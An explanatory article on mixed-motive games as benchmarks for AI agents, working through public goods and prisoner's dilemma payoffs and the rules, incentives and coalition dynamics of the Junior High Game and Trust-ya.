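# Games that mix cooperation and competition as benchmarks for AI agents

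## What mixed-motive games are and what a benchmark needs from them

A mixed-motive game is a game in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, so all of them can gain together, but each can also gain in ways that leave another worse off. AI researchers use such games as benchmarks to compare agents, which are programs that observe the state of the game and choose one player's moves. To do well, an agent needs to cooperate with players it is also competing against. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the term. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) reproduces his explanation that "mixed" describes the relationship between players, who are both partners and rivals, and not a player's uncertainty about what to want.

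### Three kinds of game

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda, arranges games by how far the players' payoffs, the numbers they try to maximize, rise and fall together. Chess is at the competitive end because whatever improves White's result worsens Black's, so the players have no reason to cooperate. Hanabi is at the opposite end. In this card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and exchange a limited number of hints. They all share one score, so no one has a reason to mislead anyone else. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test for AI because it forces players to reason about what their teammates believe and intend. A public goods game is in the middle. Players decide how much to pay into a common pot, which benefits everyone, including those who paid nothing.

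Many games fall between pure common interest and pure conflict. If two players have two moves each, and only the order in which they rank the outcomes counts, there are 144 distinct games, and in the large majority of them the players have some interest in common. Adding a third player usually creates some common interest even in a hostile game, because two players can combine against the other. Research attention does not match these proportions. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* reports, from a rough keyword search, that machine learning and reinforcement learning papers directed about 10 to 15% of their multi-agent citations to work on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2% for economics papers.

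Convenience explains some of this. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, a computer can efficiently find a solution that guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that competitive games are easy to score, since the only question is whether the AI beat its opponent. Mixed-motive games generally have neither advantage.

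Mixed-motive games differ in how sharply the players' interests conflict. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the example of a football team whose players receive a bonus for each goal they score. Each player wants the team to win but also wants to be the scorer, and these two aims mostly align. In a social dilemma, individual and group interests conflict because each player does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates.

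### A public goods game in numbers

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a public goods game with 1,120 university students in 16 places around the world. Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide, simultaneously and anonymously, how many to keep and how many to put in the pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever put it there. If player $i$ contributes $x_i$ tokens, that player ends the round with

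$$20 - x_i + 0.4\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4).$$

Moving one token from pocket to pot costs the giver one token and brings 0.4 back, a loss of 0.6 regardless of what the others do. The same token pays out 1.6 tokens across the group, a collective gain of 0.6. If each player either gives everything or keeps everything, the formula yields these results:

| Players who give all 20 | Each giver ends with | Each keeper ends with | Group total |
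|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

When a giver switches to keeping, the group moves down one row. That player always gains 12 tokens (from 32 to 44, say, or from 8 to 20), but the group's total falls by 12. If all four players keep their tokens for this reason, each finishes with 20 instead of the 32 they could have had.

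The bottom row is the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write the condition as

$$U_i(\sigma_i^*, \sigma_{-i}^*) \ge U_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } \sigma_i,$$

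where $U_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff, $\sigma_i^*$ is that player's equilibrium strategy and $\sigma_{-i}^*$ stands for the equilibrium strategies of everyone else. Nothing in the definition requires the equilibrium to be good for anybody. Nor does the dilemma hang on the particular numbers. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* gives the general case: with $N$ players and a return of $\beta$ per token to each, keeping is best for the individual whenever $\beta < 1$, and giving is best for the group whenever $N\beta > 1$. Here $\beta$ is 0.4 and $N\beta$ is 1.6.

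People often depart from the equilibrium. Over ten rounds, mean contributions in the student groups ranged from 4.9 tokens in the least cooperative place to 11.5 in the most cooperative. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that people usually start by giving about half and then slowly give less. The equilibrium therefore shows where the incentives push players, which helps when designing a test, but it predicts human play poorly.

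### Reciprocity

Cooperating can benefit a player when players meet repeatedly or hear about one another's past behavior. This is usually studied with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma. In a simple version, each player chooses whether to cooperate, which lowers their own payoff by $c$ and raises the other's by a larger amount $b$, or defect, which changes neither payoff. If the players meet only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

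Direct reciprocity means treating a player as that player has treated you. Its best-known form is tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies whatever the co-player did in the previous round. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held for programs playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A short calculation shows when it pays. Suppose that after every round the same two players meet again with probability $w$, so that a match lasts $1/(1-w)$ rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players then earn $(b-c)/(1-w)$ each. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat collects $b$ once and nothing thereafter. Cooperating is the better policy if

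$$\frac{b-c}{1-w} > b, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad w > \frac{c}{b}.$$

If help costs 1 and is worth 3, the chance of another meeting has to exceed one third.

One accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players starts a long run of retaliation, so somewhat more forgiving variants do better when players make mistakes. Tit-for-tat also requires each player to remember its dealings with every partner, and *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* points out that this becomes difficult in a large population where anyone may meet anyone.

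Indirect reciprocity means treating a player according to how that player has treated others. It depends on reputation, which is what other players know or hear about a player's past conduct. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* splits the social norm behind it into a rule for how to act towards a player with a given reputation and a rule for how an action changes the actor's reputation. The arithmetic resembles the earlier case. Among players who help everyone except known defectors, a defector whose reputation is known with probability $q$ gets $b(1-q)$ on average, while a cooperator gets $b-c$. Cooperating gives the higher payoff if $q > c/b$.

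Players have very little scope for either form of reciprocity in the public goods game. Each contribution goes to everybody, so a player can stop helping a free-rider only by also withdrawing help from the cooperators.

### Six properties of a test-bed

That limitation is one of several that led Skaggs, Richards and colleagues at Brigham Young University to design the Junior High Game, in which players give, keep or steal tokens to become popular. In *Fostering Collective Action in Complex Societies Using Community-Based Agents* (2024), they began by listing six properties that a test-bed (an environment for studying agents) should share with human societies.

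The first requirement on the list is a large and flexible strategy space. Agents should often face situations they have never met, and be able to help or harm particular individuals and subgroups. A program can play a small game well by memorising the right move for each position, so its score is weak evidence that it can reason about new positions.

A benchmark game should combine conflicting interests with high interdependence. The players' interests should be neither fully shared nor fully opposed, and each player should need some of the others, though not necessarily all, to reach its goals. Interdependence makes cooperation necessary, and conflicting interests make it hard to obtain. Skaggs and colleagues also want players to need each other in more than one way, both to build themselves up (as in trade) and to remove a common threat (as in war), since an agent may be good at one and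 very bad at the other.

Players should have unequal power, at least partly because of what they did earlier in the game. Then choosing an ally affects who is strong later, and the strong have different options from the weak. Play should also never converge permanently. The social structure should keep changing, and no single strategy should be best regardless of what the others do. Otherwise, an agent would have to solve the problem only once. Finally, the game should scale to societies of tens or hundreds of players. Two players alone cannot form a coalition against a third or gossip about one.

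Skaggs and colleagues find that every familiar test-bed lacks something. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has conflicting interests, but in their view it does not directly represent a changing society of many players, and its strategy space is neither large nor flexible. Public goods games can involve large groups, but players can act only on the group as a whole. This criticism fits the plain game better than some of its variants. In half of their experiment, Herrmann and colleagues let players fine each other after seeing the contributions, and each token spent on a fine took three from its target. Players could then harm an individual, and in some places they fined high contributors as heavily as low ones. But they still could not help an individual, and everyone started each round with 20 tokens, so no one could build up power.

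The objection to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate and break alliances, is narrower. The game is zero-sum, so the players can never all gain together, though two powers can cooperate to profit at the expense of a third. Skaggs and colleagues acknowledge that Welfare Diplomacy, a later variant that is not zero-sum, potentially meets many of their requirements.

The list deserves some caution, because the people who drew it up also built the Junior High Game and judged for themselves that it has all six properties. On scalability, for instance, the rules work for any number of players, but the published games had about ten. Results from a game that resembles society also may not carry over to real use. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) raises this doubt about stylised negotiation games for language models, whose behaviour can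 depend heavily on context.

### Scores that depend on the co-players

Even a game with all six properties would have a further difficulty. An agent's score depends on its co-players, so it is not a fixed property of the agent. In the student experiment, a player who always keeps all 20 tokens would earn 33.8 tokens a round beside three people who each give 11.5, the average in the most cooperative place. The same player would earn 25.9 beside three people who each give 4.9, the average in the least cooperative place. Both figures assume that the co-players don't react.

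Changing the other players can also reverse a ranking. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with $b=3$, $c=1$ and a 90% chance of another round, a program that always defects beats tit-for-tat by 3 to −1 in a single match. Among many tit-for-tat players, however, tit-for-tat earns 20 from each partner while the defector still earns 3. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, classify most classical strategies as "partners", which achieve mutual cooperation and do well in large populations, or "rivals", which never let a co-player get ahead and do well in head-to-head matches. Their exhaustive search also found strategies that are both, so the trade-off is not absolute, at least in the repeated two-player games they studied.

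A benchmark must therefore specify the other players as carefully as the rules. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) scores trained agents among background players they never met in training. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) also varies the proportion of tested agents to background players. In a "resident" test, copies of the agent outnumber a few outsiders, which shows whether the agent's way of cooperating still works when some players do not cooperate. In a "visitor" test, the agent is alone among unfamiliar players and has to pick up their conventions. A score from either test still depends on which players the designers chose.

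A benchmark also needs to specify whose payoff counts. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* separates the perspective of an individual pursuing its own goals from that of a planner concerned with the whole population's welfare. These perspectives can conflict. In the public goods table, the lone keeper has the highest individual score, 44 tokens, but that player's group has 12 fewer tokens in total than a group of four givers. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) uses the tested agents' average payoff as its main measure, partly because the total over all players is always zero in zero-sum games. It suggests also checking the background players' average to see whether the tested agents did well by harming them.

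Averages also don't show how evenly payoffs are distributed. If four players each give 15 tokens, they end with 29 apiece, a total of 116. If three players give everything and one keeps everything, the total is still 116, but the givers end with 24 each and the keeper with 44. For the Junior High Game, Skaggs and colleagues therefore report three measures: the popularity of each type of player, the average popularity of the whole society, and the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same amount.

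## The rules and incentives of a game of giving, keeping and stealing

In the Junior High Game, popularity is a player's score, and it also increases the effect of the player's tokens. Everyone tries to become as popular as possible over a series of rounds, often 20 to 30. *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies* (Kretchmer and Crandall, 2026) starts every player with a popularity of 100.

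Each player gets a new allowance of tokens every round and can keep them, give them to other players or use them to steal. Keeping tokens roughly maintains the player's own popularity and protects it against theft. Giving tokens raises another player's popularity but not the giver's. Stealing lowers another player's popularity and raises the thief's. Skaggs and colleagues allow two tokens for every player in the game, so each player in an eight-player game gets 16. The effects depend on the share of the allowance that goes to each use, and the number of tokens only determines how finely players can divide it.

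### The four equations

Let $x_{i,j}(\tau)$ be the share of player $j$'s tokens that $j$ uses on player $i$ in round $\tau$. The share is positive if $j$ gives tokens to $i$ or keeps them ($i = j$), and negative if $j$ steals from $i$. The absolute values of a player's shares add up to 1 in each round, so players can't save tokens for later. A player can't both give to and steal from the same co-player in one round. In the equations, $x^+$ is the size of a positive share and $x^-$ is the size of a negative one.

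Suppose Ann has 16 tokens. She keeps 4, gives 8 to Ben and uses 4 to steal from Cal. Her shares are 0.25 for herself, 0.5 for Ben and −0.25 for Cal.

Player $i$'s popularity at the start of round $\tau$ is

$$P_i(\tau) = \max\Big(0,\; (1-\alpha)^{\tau-1} P_i^{\text{init}} + \sum_j I_{i,j}(\tau-1)\Big). \qquad (1)$$

Player $i$ starts with popularity $P_i^{\text{init}}$. The update rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly new events replace old ones. The influence $I_{i,j}$ is the running total of player $j$'s effect on $i$'s popularity, and the sum runs over all players, including $i$. A player's popularity is everyone's influence on it plus what remains of the starting amount, and it can't fall below zero.

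Influence begins at zero, $I_{i,j}(0)=0$, and after each round becomes

$$I_{i,j}(\tau) = \alpha V_{i,j}(\tau) + (1-\alpha)\, I_{i,j}(\tau-1), \qquad (2)$$

where $V_{i,j}(\tau)$ is the effect on $i$ of what $j$ did in that round alone. This effect has one formula for what players do to others and one for what they do for themselves:

$$V_{i,j}(\tau) = P_j(\tau)\big[c^{\text{give}} x^+_{i,j}(\tau) - c^{\text{take}}_i(\tau)\, x^-_{i,j}(\tau)\big] \quad \text{if } i \ne j,$$

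$$V_{i,i}(\tau) = P_i(\tau)\Big[c^{\text{keep}} x^+_{i,i}(\tau) + \sum_k c^{\text{take}}_k(\tau)\, x^-_{k,i}(\tau)\Big]. \qquad (3)$$

The multipliers $c^{\text{give}}$ and $c^{\text{keep}}$ set how much a token is worth when it is given or kept. The sum in the second line is the total player $i$ stole from all victims $k$. Both lines begin with the popularity of the player spending the tokens, so a more popular player's tokens have a larger effect.

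The multiplier for stealing depends on how well the victim $k$ is defended:

$$c^{\text{take}}_k(\tau) = c^{\text{take}} \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{x^+_{k,k}(\tau)\,P_k(\tau)}{\sum_j x^-_{k,j}(\tau)\,P_j(\tau)}\right). \qquad (4)$$

The top of the fraction is $k$'s defence, which is the share of tokens $k$ kept multiplied by $k$'s popularity. The bottom is the combined attack on $k$, with each thief's share weighted by that thief's popularity. If nobody attacks $k$, the multiplier is zero.

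The standard settings are $\alpha = 0.2$, $c^{\text{keep}} = 0.95$, $c^{\text{give}} = 1.3$ and $c^{\text{take}} = 1.6$. Skaggs and colleagues set the giving multiplier above 1 to represent the gains from trade. They typically make successful theft the most valuable use of a token and keeping it the least valuable.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each have a popularity of 100, and Cal has kept no tokens. Ann gives half her tokens to Ben, uses a quarter to steal from Cal and keeps the rest. Her effect on Ben is $100 \times 1.3 \times 0.5 = 65$, and her effect on Cal is $-100 \times 1.6 \times 0.25 = -40$. Her effect on herself is 23.75 from keeping and 40 from stealing. If Cal had kept 2 of his 16 tokens, his defence would have been 12.5 against Ann's attack of 25. This would have halved the stealing multiplier to 0.8, and he would have lost 20 instead of 40.

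This example follows a simple rule hidden in equation (4). Write $A_k$ for the strength of the attack on player $k$ and $D_k$ for the strength of the defence. Multiplying the formula for $c^{\text{take}}_k$ by $A_k$ gives the total effect of theft on the victim:

$$c^{\text{take}} \max(0,\; A_k - D_k).$$

Only the part of an attack that exceeds the defence does damage. If the defence is at least as strong as the attack, the thieves get nothing and have wasted their tokens.

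### From one round to the next

Together, equations (1) and (2) give a short rule for updating popularity. As long as a player stays above zero, putting (2) into (1) for the next round yields

$$P_i(\tau+1) = (1-\alpha)\Big[(1-\alpha)^{\tau-1}P_i^{\text{init}} + \sum_j I_{i,j}(\tau-1)\Big] + \alpha \sum_j V_{i,j}(\tau).$$

The bracket is simply the player's current popularity. With the standard settings, this becomes

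$$P_i(\tau+1) = 0.8\,P_i(\tau) + 0.2 \sum_j V_{i,j}(\tau).$$

Everyone loses a fifth of their popularity each round and has to replace it with that round's token effects. Growth rates therefore vary widely with how players use their tokens and what they receive in return. The figures in the table below and in all later payoff calculations were derived for this reference from the four equations and don't appear in the published papers.

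| A player who starts at 100 and in every round... | Change per round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| steals with all tokens from players who have no defence | +12% | 311 |
| gives all tokens to an equal who does the same | +6% | 179 |
| keeps all tokens | −1% | 90 |
| gives all tokens and receives nothing | −20% | 11 |
| uses all tokens on attacks that the victim blocks | −20% | 11 |

The first row assumes that the thief can keep finding such victims and that nobody retaliates. *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics* (Skaggs and Crandall, 2025) shows the same patterns in a constructed example with eight players. Two players give each other everything, and their scores rise. Another player keeps everything for four rounds, while a lone attacker's attacks all fail. If both began at 100, the keeper would have 96 after those four rounds and the attacker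 41. In the fifth round, a second, much stronger thief joins the attack, and keeping everything is no longer enough to stop it.

In the recursion, each unit of popularity-weighted tokens adds 1.3 for the society as a whole when given and 0.95 when kept. Successful stealing adds nothing, because the thief gains exactly what the victim loses. If everyone stole from defenceless co-players in every round, total popularity would shrink by 20% a round, as long as nobody reached zero.

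Equation (1) reports a negative total as a popularity of zero, but equation (2) keeps the negative influence. A player whose total is −29 therefore has a popularity of 0, while the negative total carries over and shrinks by a fifth each round. The player's own tokens have no effect because their weight is zero, so only gifts from others can bring the player back above zero. The equations also give thieves full credit for a theft even if the victim had less than that to lose, which matters for large coalitions.

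### Two players and one round

The table shows the outcomes for two players who both start with a popularity of 100 and each put all their tokens into giving, keeping or stealing. The first number in each cell is the row player's popularity after the round, and the second is the co-player's.

| | Co-player gives | Co-player keeps | Co-player steals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player gives** | 106, 106 | 80, 125 | 48, 138 |
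| **Player keeps** | 125, 80 | 99, 99 | 99, 80 |
| **Player steals** | 138, 48 | 80, 99 | 80, 80 |

For example, when a giver meets a thief, both retain 80 from the previous round. The thief receives a gift worth $0.2 \times 1.3 \times 100 = 26$ and steals $0.2 \times 1.6 \times 100 = 32$, ending with 138. The giver receives nothing and loses 32, ending with 48.

Keeping always yields more than giving. The player ends with 125 instead of 106 against a giver, 99 instead of 80 against a keeper, and 99 instead of 48 against a thief. A player who only cares about popularity in this round therefore never gives. Stealing yields the most against a giver, but if the co-player never gives either, a thief ends with 80 and a keeper with 99. In the only equilibrium, both players keep everything and end with 99 each. They would each have 106 if both gave, so the one-round game is a social dilemma.

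The dilemma doesn't depend on the exact settings. A gift does nothing for the giver, so keeping beats giving whenever a kept token has any value. Mutual giving is better for both players than mutual keeping as long as the giving multiplier is larger than the keeping multiplier. Changing $\alpha$ changes the size of the gains and losses but not their order.

Players can also divide their tokens, which makes cooperation safer. In a two-player game, each player has four tokens. If both keep two and give two, each ends with 102.5, which is 3.5 less than if both give everything. Against a co-player who steals with all four tokens, a player who splits them evenly between keeping and giving ends with 73.5, while one who gives everything ends with 48. The co-player gets 109 by stealing from the player who splits, but would get 112 by keeping all their own tokens. Between equally popular players,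 stealing stops being the most profitable response once the other player keeps about 41% of their tokens. Free-riding remains a problem because the co-player can still gain by accepting gifts and giving nothing back.

Repeating the game gives players a reason to give, since a partner who gets nothing back can stop giving. But punishing a thief is harder here than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a betrayed player can retaliate as strongly as before. After one robbery, the thief has 138 tokens and the victim only 48. If the thief continues to steal and the victim keeps everything, they have 139 and 19 after the second round, then 150 and 0 after the third. The thief then has nothing left to steal and can only keep tokens, so its total slowly falls, reaching 144 by the seventh round. Two players who give to each other from the start have 142 each after six rounds and 150 after seven,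 so robbing a partner is the better plan only if the game ends within six rounds.

A victim usually needs help from someone else, because stealing back wouldn't be enough to rescue them. Against a thief who keeps nothing, stealing back offsets exactly as much damage as keeping does, but keeping also earns 0.95 per unit.

### Coalitions and unequal power

Because the defence is subtracted from the combined attack, several thieves can break a defence that would stop any one of them. Let $n$ thieves, all at 100, attack a player at 100 who keeps everything. Equation (4) gives a stealing multiplier of $1.6(1 - 1/n)$, so each thief ends the round with

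$$80 + 32\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

| Thieves | Each thief ends with | The victim ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 99 |
| 2 | 96 | 67 |
| 3 | 101.3 | 35 |
| 4 | 104 | 3 |
| 5 | 105.6 | 0 |
| 6 | 106.7 | 0 |

Two thieves badly hurt the victim, but both would have done better by keeping their tokens and finishing with 99. With three thieves, stealing yields more than keeping, but it takes at least six for stealing to yield more than mutual giving, which yields 106. In this setting, attacking a well-defended equal usually yields less than peaceful trade, even if the attack succeeds.

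The last two rows depend on how the equations credit thieves. Six thieves together gain 160 from a victim who had only 99 to lose. If the game capped their combined gain at what the victim had to lose, each thief would end with 96.5, and robbing a fully defended equal would never beat mutual giving.

Most players don't keep everything, however, because then they can't trade. Against someone who keeps nothing, each thief ends with 112, however many take part. If the victim keeps a quarter of their tokens, a lone thief gets 104 and two thieves get 108 each. A trading player is therefore a tempting target for a much smaller coalition. More generally, a successful attack multiplies each thief's popularity by

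$$0.8 + 0.32\left(1 - \frac{D}{A}\right),$$

where $D$ is the strength of the defence and $A$ the strength of the combined attack. Theft beats keeping if the attack is more than about 2.5 times as strong as the defence. It beats giving and receiving among equals if the attack is more than about 5.3 times as strong.

An attack can be strong because the thief is popular, as well as because many players join it. Suppose a player with a popularity of 200 steals from a player with a popularity of 50 who keeps everything. The attack is 200 and the defence is 50, so the stealing multiplier is $1.6 \times (1 - 50/200) = 1.2$. The thief ends with a popularity of $160 + 0.2 \times 1.2 \times 200 = 208$, and the victim ends with $40 + 9.5 - 48 = 1.5$. Keeping everything would have protected the victim from any single thief with a popularity of 50 or less, but here the victim still loses almost all its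 popularity.

Those two players have other ways to deal with each other:

| What the two players do | Player at 200 ends with | Player at 50 ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Both give everything | 173 | 92 |
| The strong player gives a quarter and keeps the rest; the weak player gives everything | 201.5 | 53 |
| Both keep everything | 198 | 49.5 |
| The strong player steals with everything; the weak player keeps everything | 208 | 1.5 |
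| The strong player keeps everything; the weak player gives everything | 211 | 40 |

If both players give everything, the strong player loses popularity because the weak player's tokens are worth so little. An exchange of equal value (second row) benefits both players, but the strong one gains less than 1%. The strong player could instead end with 212 by exchanging all tokens with another player at 200. Strong players therefore have a reason to trade with one another and little reason to include the weak. Skaggs and Crandall similarly write that players of the game with stronger associates are often in a better position to thrive.

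The bottom two rows show two ways a strong player can profit at a weaker player's expense. In a single round, the strong player does slightly better by accepting gifts and returning nothing than by robbing a defended player. The weak player also does much better by giving, with 40 instead of 1.5. A threat of robbery could therefore make one-sided giving look attractive to both players. Players can't make threats as a move, but they can learn what a strong co-player tends to do to those who don't give.

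This is one reason starting positions and early rounds matter so much. An early theft or a good alliance gives a player more weight in the next round, which makes it easier to attract partners or overcome defences. The starting popularity itself matters less over time, because only 80% of it survives each round. A starting amount of 100 contributes 10.7 to a player's score after ten updates and 1.2 after twenty. Nearly all the rest of the score comes from players' keeping, giving and stealing.

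### Popularity and reputation

Kretchmer and Crandall describe popularity as representing wealth and power in the game. Despite the name, the equations don't require other players to like whoever has a lot of it, and a player can acquire it by trading or by stealing. Completely different conduct can therefore produce almost the same popularity. A thief who robs an equal partner goes from 100 to 138 in one round, while two players who give to each other need six rounds to pass 138.

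The game has no score for reputation, so players must judge one another's conduct from what they can see. In Skaggs and colleagues' set-up, everyone can see every player's popularity and the full table of influences, for past rounds as well as the latest one. Token allocations are private, and each player sees only the tokens they allocate and those that others use on them.

The influence table lets players work out much of what is hidden. Rearranging equation (2) gives the effect of player $j$'s latest move on player $i$:

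$$V_{i,j}(\tau) = \frac{I_{i,j}(\tau) - 0.8\,I_{i,j}(\tau-1)}{0.2}.$$

If this effect is positive, $j$ gave tokens to $i$, and dividing it by $1.3\,P_j(\tau)$ gives the share of $j$'s tokens that $i$ received. Suppose $j$ has a popularity of 150 and $j$'s influence on $i$ rises from 10 to 27.5. The effect of the round was $(27.5 - 8)/0.2 = 97.5$, and $97.5/(1.3 \times 150) = 0.5$, so $j$ gave half of their tokens to $i$. Anyone in the game can work this out without seeing the tokens.

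Glancing at the table is less reliable than doing the calculation, because influence combines generosity with power. A player at 50 who gives someone everything adds 13 to the table, the same as a player at 100 who gives half. The second player was less generous but did just as much good. Someone looking for a powerful ally may care most about the total effect, while someone judging whether a player is trustworthy may care more about the share given.

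Influence also fades. A full gift from a player at 100 adds 26 to the running total, but only 2.8 of that remains ten rounds later. The current table therefore mostly shows recent behaviour, though players can still find an old gift or theft by going back through earlier tables.

Failed attacks are harder to see. If the victim blocks an attack completely, it has no effect, and the attacker's influence on the victim continues to fade. The victim knows about the attempt because players can see tokens used on them. Other players could, in principle, calculate how much the attacker gave, kept and successfully stole, and notice that some tokens are missing, but they might not be able to tell who the target was.

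Even with a complete record of past actions, players still have to judge what each player deserves. A theft that punishes an aggressor can have the same negative effect as an unprovoked one, so players have to look at the order of events to tell them apart. They also have to decide whether punishment is justified and whether helping a thief is itself bad conduct. Indirect reciprocity relies on social norms for making these judgments, and players have to supply their own.

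Researchers can vary how much of this record agents have without changing how tokens work. *Revisiting the Evolution of Cooperation in Complex Societies* (Skaggs and Crandall, 2026) compares three levels of information. At the lowest level, agents can react only to the society's overall behaviour, much as in a public goods game. At the next, they can track how each partner has treated them, which makes direct reciprocity possible. At the highest, they can also observe how others treat one another, which indirect reciprocity requires. Popularity has the same effect on tokens at all three levels, so the comparison separates the effect of power from the effect of knowing how others behave.

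### A game among seven people

Skaggs and colleagues illustrate how these incentives can affect play with a game among seven experienced human players, labelled p0 to p6. In the opening rounds, the players mainly gave tokens, apparently at random. By round 9, they had split into a group of four (p2, p3, p4 and p6) and a group of three (p0, p1 and p5), and gave tokens only to others in their own group. Everyone's popularity had risen, but the members of the larger group were more popular.

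In round 13, p1 attacked p6 and briefly became more popular. One round later, p6 retaliated together with p2 and p3. In the smaller group, p5 began attacking the other side, but p0 and p1 didn't join in. The fighting lasted several rounds, and by round 17 the smaller group had no power left.

The payoff calculations help explain this result. A lone attack on someone who is busy trading can gain the attacker a lot for one round, but the response depends on how many players come to the victim's aid. If three players of equal strength attack one who keeps everything, the target falls from 100 to 35 in a single round. The larger group also had more popularity per member, and three of its four members struck back together in round 14.

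The winners then turned on one another. After the war, p3 kept most of their tokens while p2, p4 and p6 continued to trade. Eventually p2 began attacking p3, p4 joined later, and p3 lost popularity. Skaggs and colleagues don't report why the players acted as they did. One possibility is that p3 no longer needed the group once the outside threat had gone. Keeping is safe against a single equal, but over five rounds a player who keeps everything shrinks by 5%, while one in full trade grows by 34%. Former allies who continue to trade with each other can therefore become strong enough to break the defence.

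The attack on p3 may not have been the most profitable choice. If three players began at the same popularity and two traders attacked a full keeper after five such rounds, the attackers would gain about 0.6% in that round, against 6% if they had continued trading. The gain would be larger if p3 kept fewer tokens. The attackers may also have wanted to punish p3 or weaken a rival, and popularity in one round doesn't measure those motives.

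Instead of fighting, all seven players could have become very popular by giving equally to one another throughout, as Skaggs and colleagues point out. If everyone started with a popularity of 100, twenty rounds of this would raise each player's to about 321. The example shows that the rules allow groups to form, fight and split, but one game can't show how often this happens. Skaggs and colleagues find that each game they play or watch develops differently.

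### Trust-ya and status without power

Popularity in the Junior High Game directly increases what a player can do. In *Trust-ya*, Huang, Jung and colleagues (2021) instead designed a game that separates visible status from wealth and power. Following the sociologist Cecilia Ridgeway, they treat status as esteem and influence that others grant.

Three or more players try to collect coins from a central pile. In each round, a player either takes a fixed number of coins or gives a fixed number from the pile to someone else. A player who receives coins can bet them on the draw of a card, then decide how much of any winnings to share with the givers. Large bets pay disproportionately well, because for the same ordinary card, a bet of $i$ coins pays in proportion to $2^{i/2} - 1$. If gifts are two coins each, a player with seven supporters can bet 14 coins, for a factor of 127. If the same eight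 players instead form two groups, each with a leader and three supporters, each leader can bet 6 coins, for a factor of only 7. The group therefore gains by choosing one leader, but each player would rather be the leader and keep the winnings.

Players can spend coins on emoji that appear next to their names. These status symbols have no intrinsic value and are the players' only means of communication. Everyone can see them, but each player's wealth is hidden. Real power comes partly from protection cards, which turn a face card from a loss into a payout. A player with too few supporters can lose these cards. In the anonymous human games, keeping the protection card for kings required support from half the players. In the Junior High Game, by contrast, everyone's power is visible and players have to work out how the others have behaved.

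A symbol without value can still help a group coordinate. Huang and colleagues simulated players who give their coins to whoever has the most emoji. When all the players bought an emoji every round, they performed poorly because nobody stood out. When they bought one only after receiving support in the previous round, the group earned a lot and shared it fairly evenly, because the emoji showed who already had support.

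Huang and colleagues also ran about six design sessions with people and two anonymous games, with seven and eight players. One or two leaders usually emerged quickly, and rivals sometimes tried to outdo each other in buying emoji. Typically, one player finished with about a quarter of the wealth, while about half the players had very little. The participants came from the research team and its laboratory, so these pilot tests can't show how people in general would play. In one case, though, a symbol acquired meaning. A player called Bob bought many hamburger emoji, the cheapest kind, and won, and in later games players associated the hamburger with Bob and with winning.

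## Evolutionary simulations: which strategies survive

In an evolutionary simulation, strategies that earn more than average become more common and those that earn less become rarer. The agents don't need to understand the game or plan ahead. Researchers use these simulations to find out which strategies would last if agents kept copying whoever was doing well.

The standard tool is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published in 1978. Let $x_i$ be the share of the population that uses strategy $i$, and $f_i$ the average payoff of that strategy in the current population. The share then changes at the rate

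$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f}), \qquad \bar{f} = \sum_j x_j f_j,$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average payoff over everyone. Because the right-hand side begins with $x_i$, a strategy that nobody uses at the start never appears. Researchers have to choose the competitors in advance.

The earlier example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how this works. There, tit-for-tat earns 20 against itself and −1 against a player who always defects, while the defector earns 3. Two defectors earn nothing from each other. If a share $x$ of the population plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, the replicator equation becomes

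$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(18x - 1).$$

Tit-for-tat spreads if more than 1 in 18 players use it. Below that, tit-for-tat players meet each other too rarely to make up for what they lose to defectors, and they die out.

A small group invades a society if its share grows, and it displaces the residents if it keeps growing until none are left. A resident strategy $R$ is evolutionarily stable against an invader $M$ if a small enough group of invaders always earns less than the residents. This requires either $E(R,R) > E(M,R)$, or $E(R,R) = E(M,R)$ and $E(R,M) > E(M,M)$, where $E(X,Y)$ is what $X$ earns against $Y$. In the example, tit-for-tat and always defecting are each stable against the other. Players earn 20 per match in the tit-for-tat society and nothing in the defecting one, so stability doesn't show that a strategy is good for anyone.

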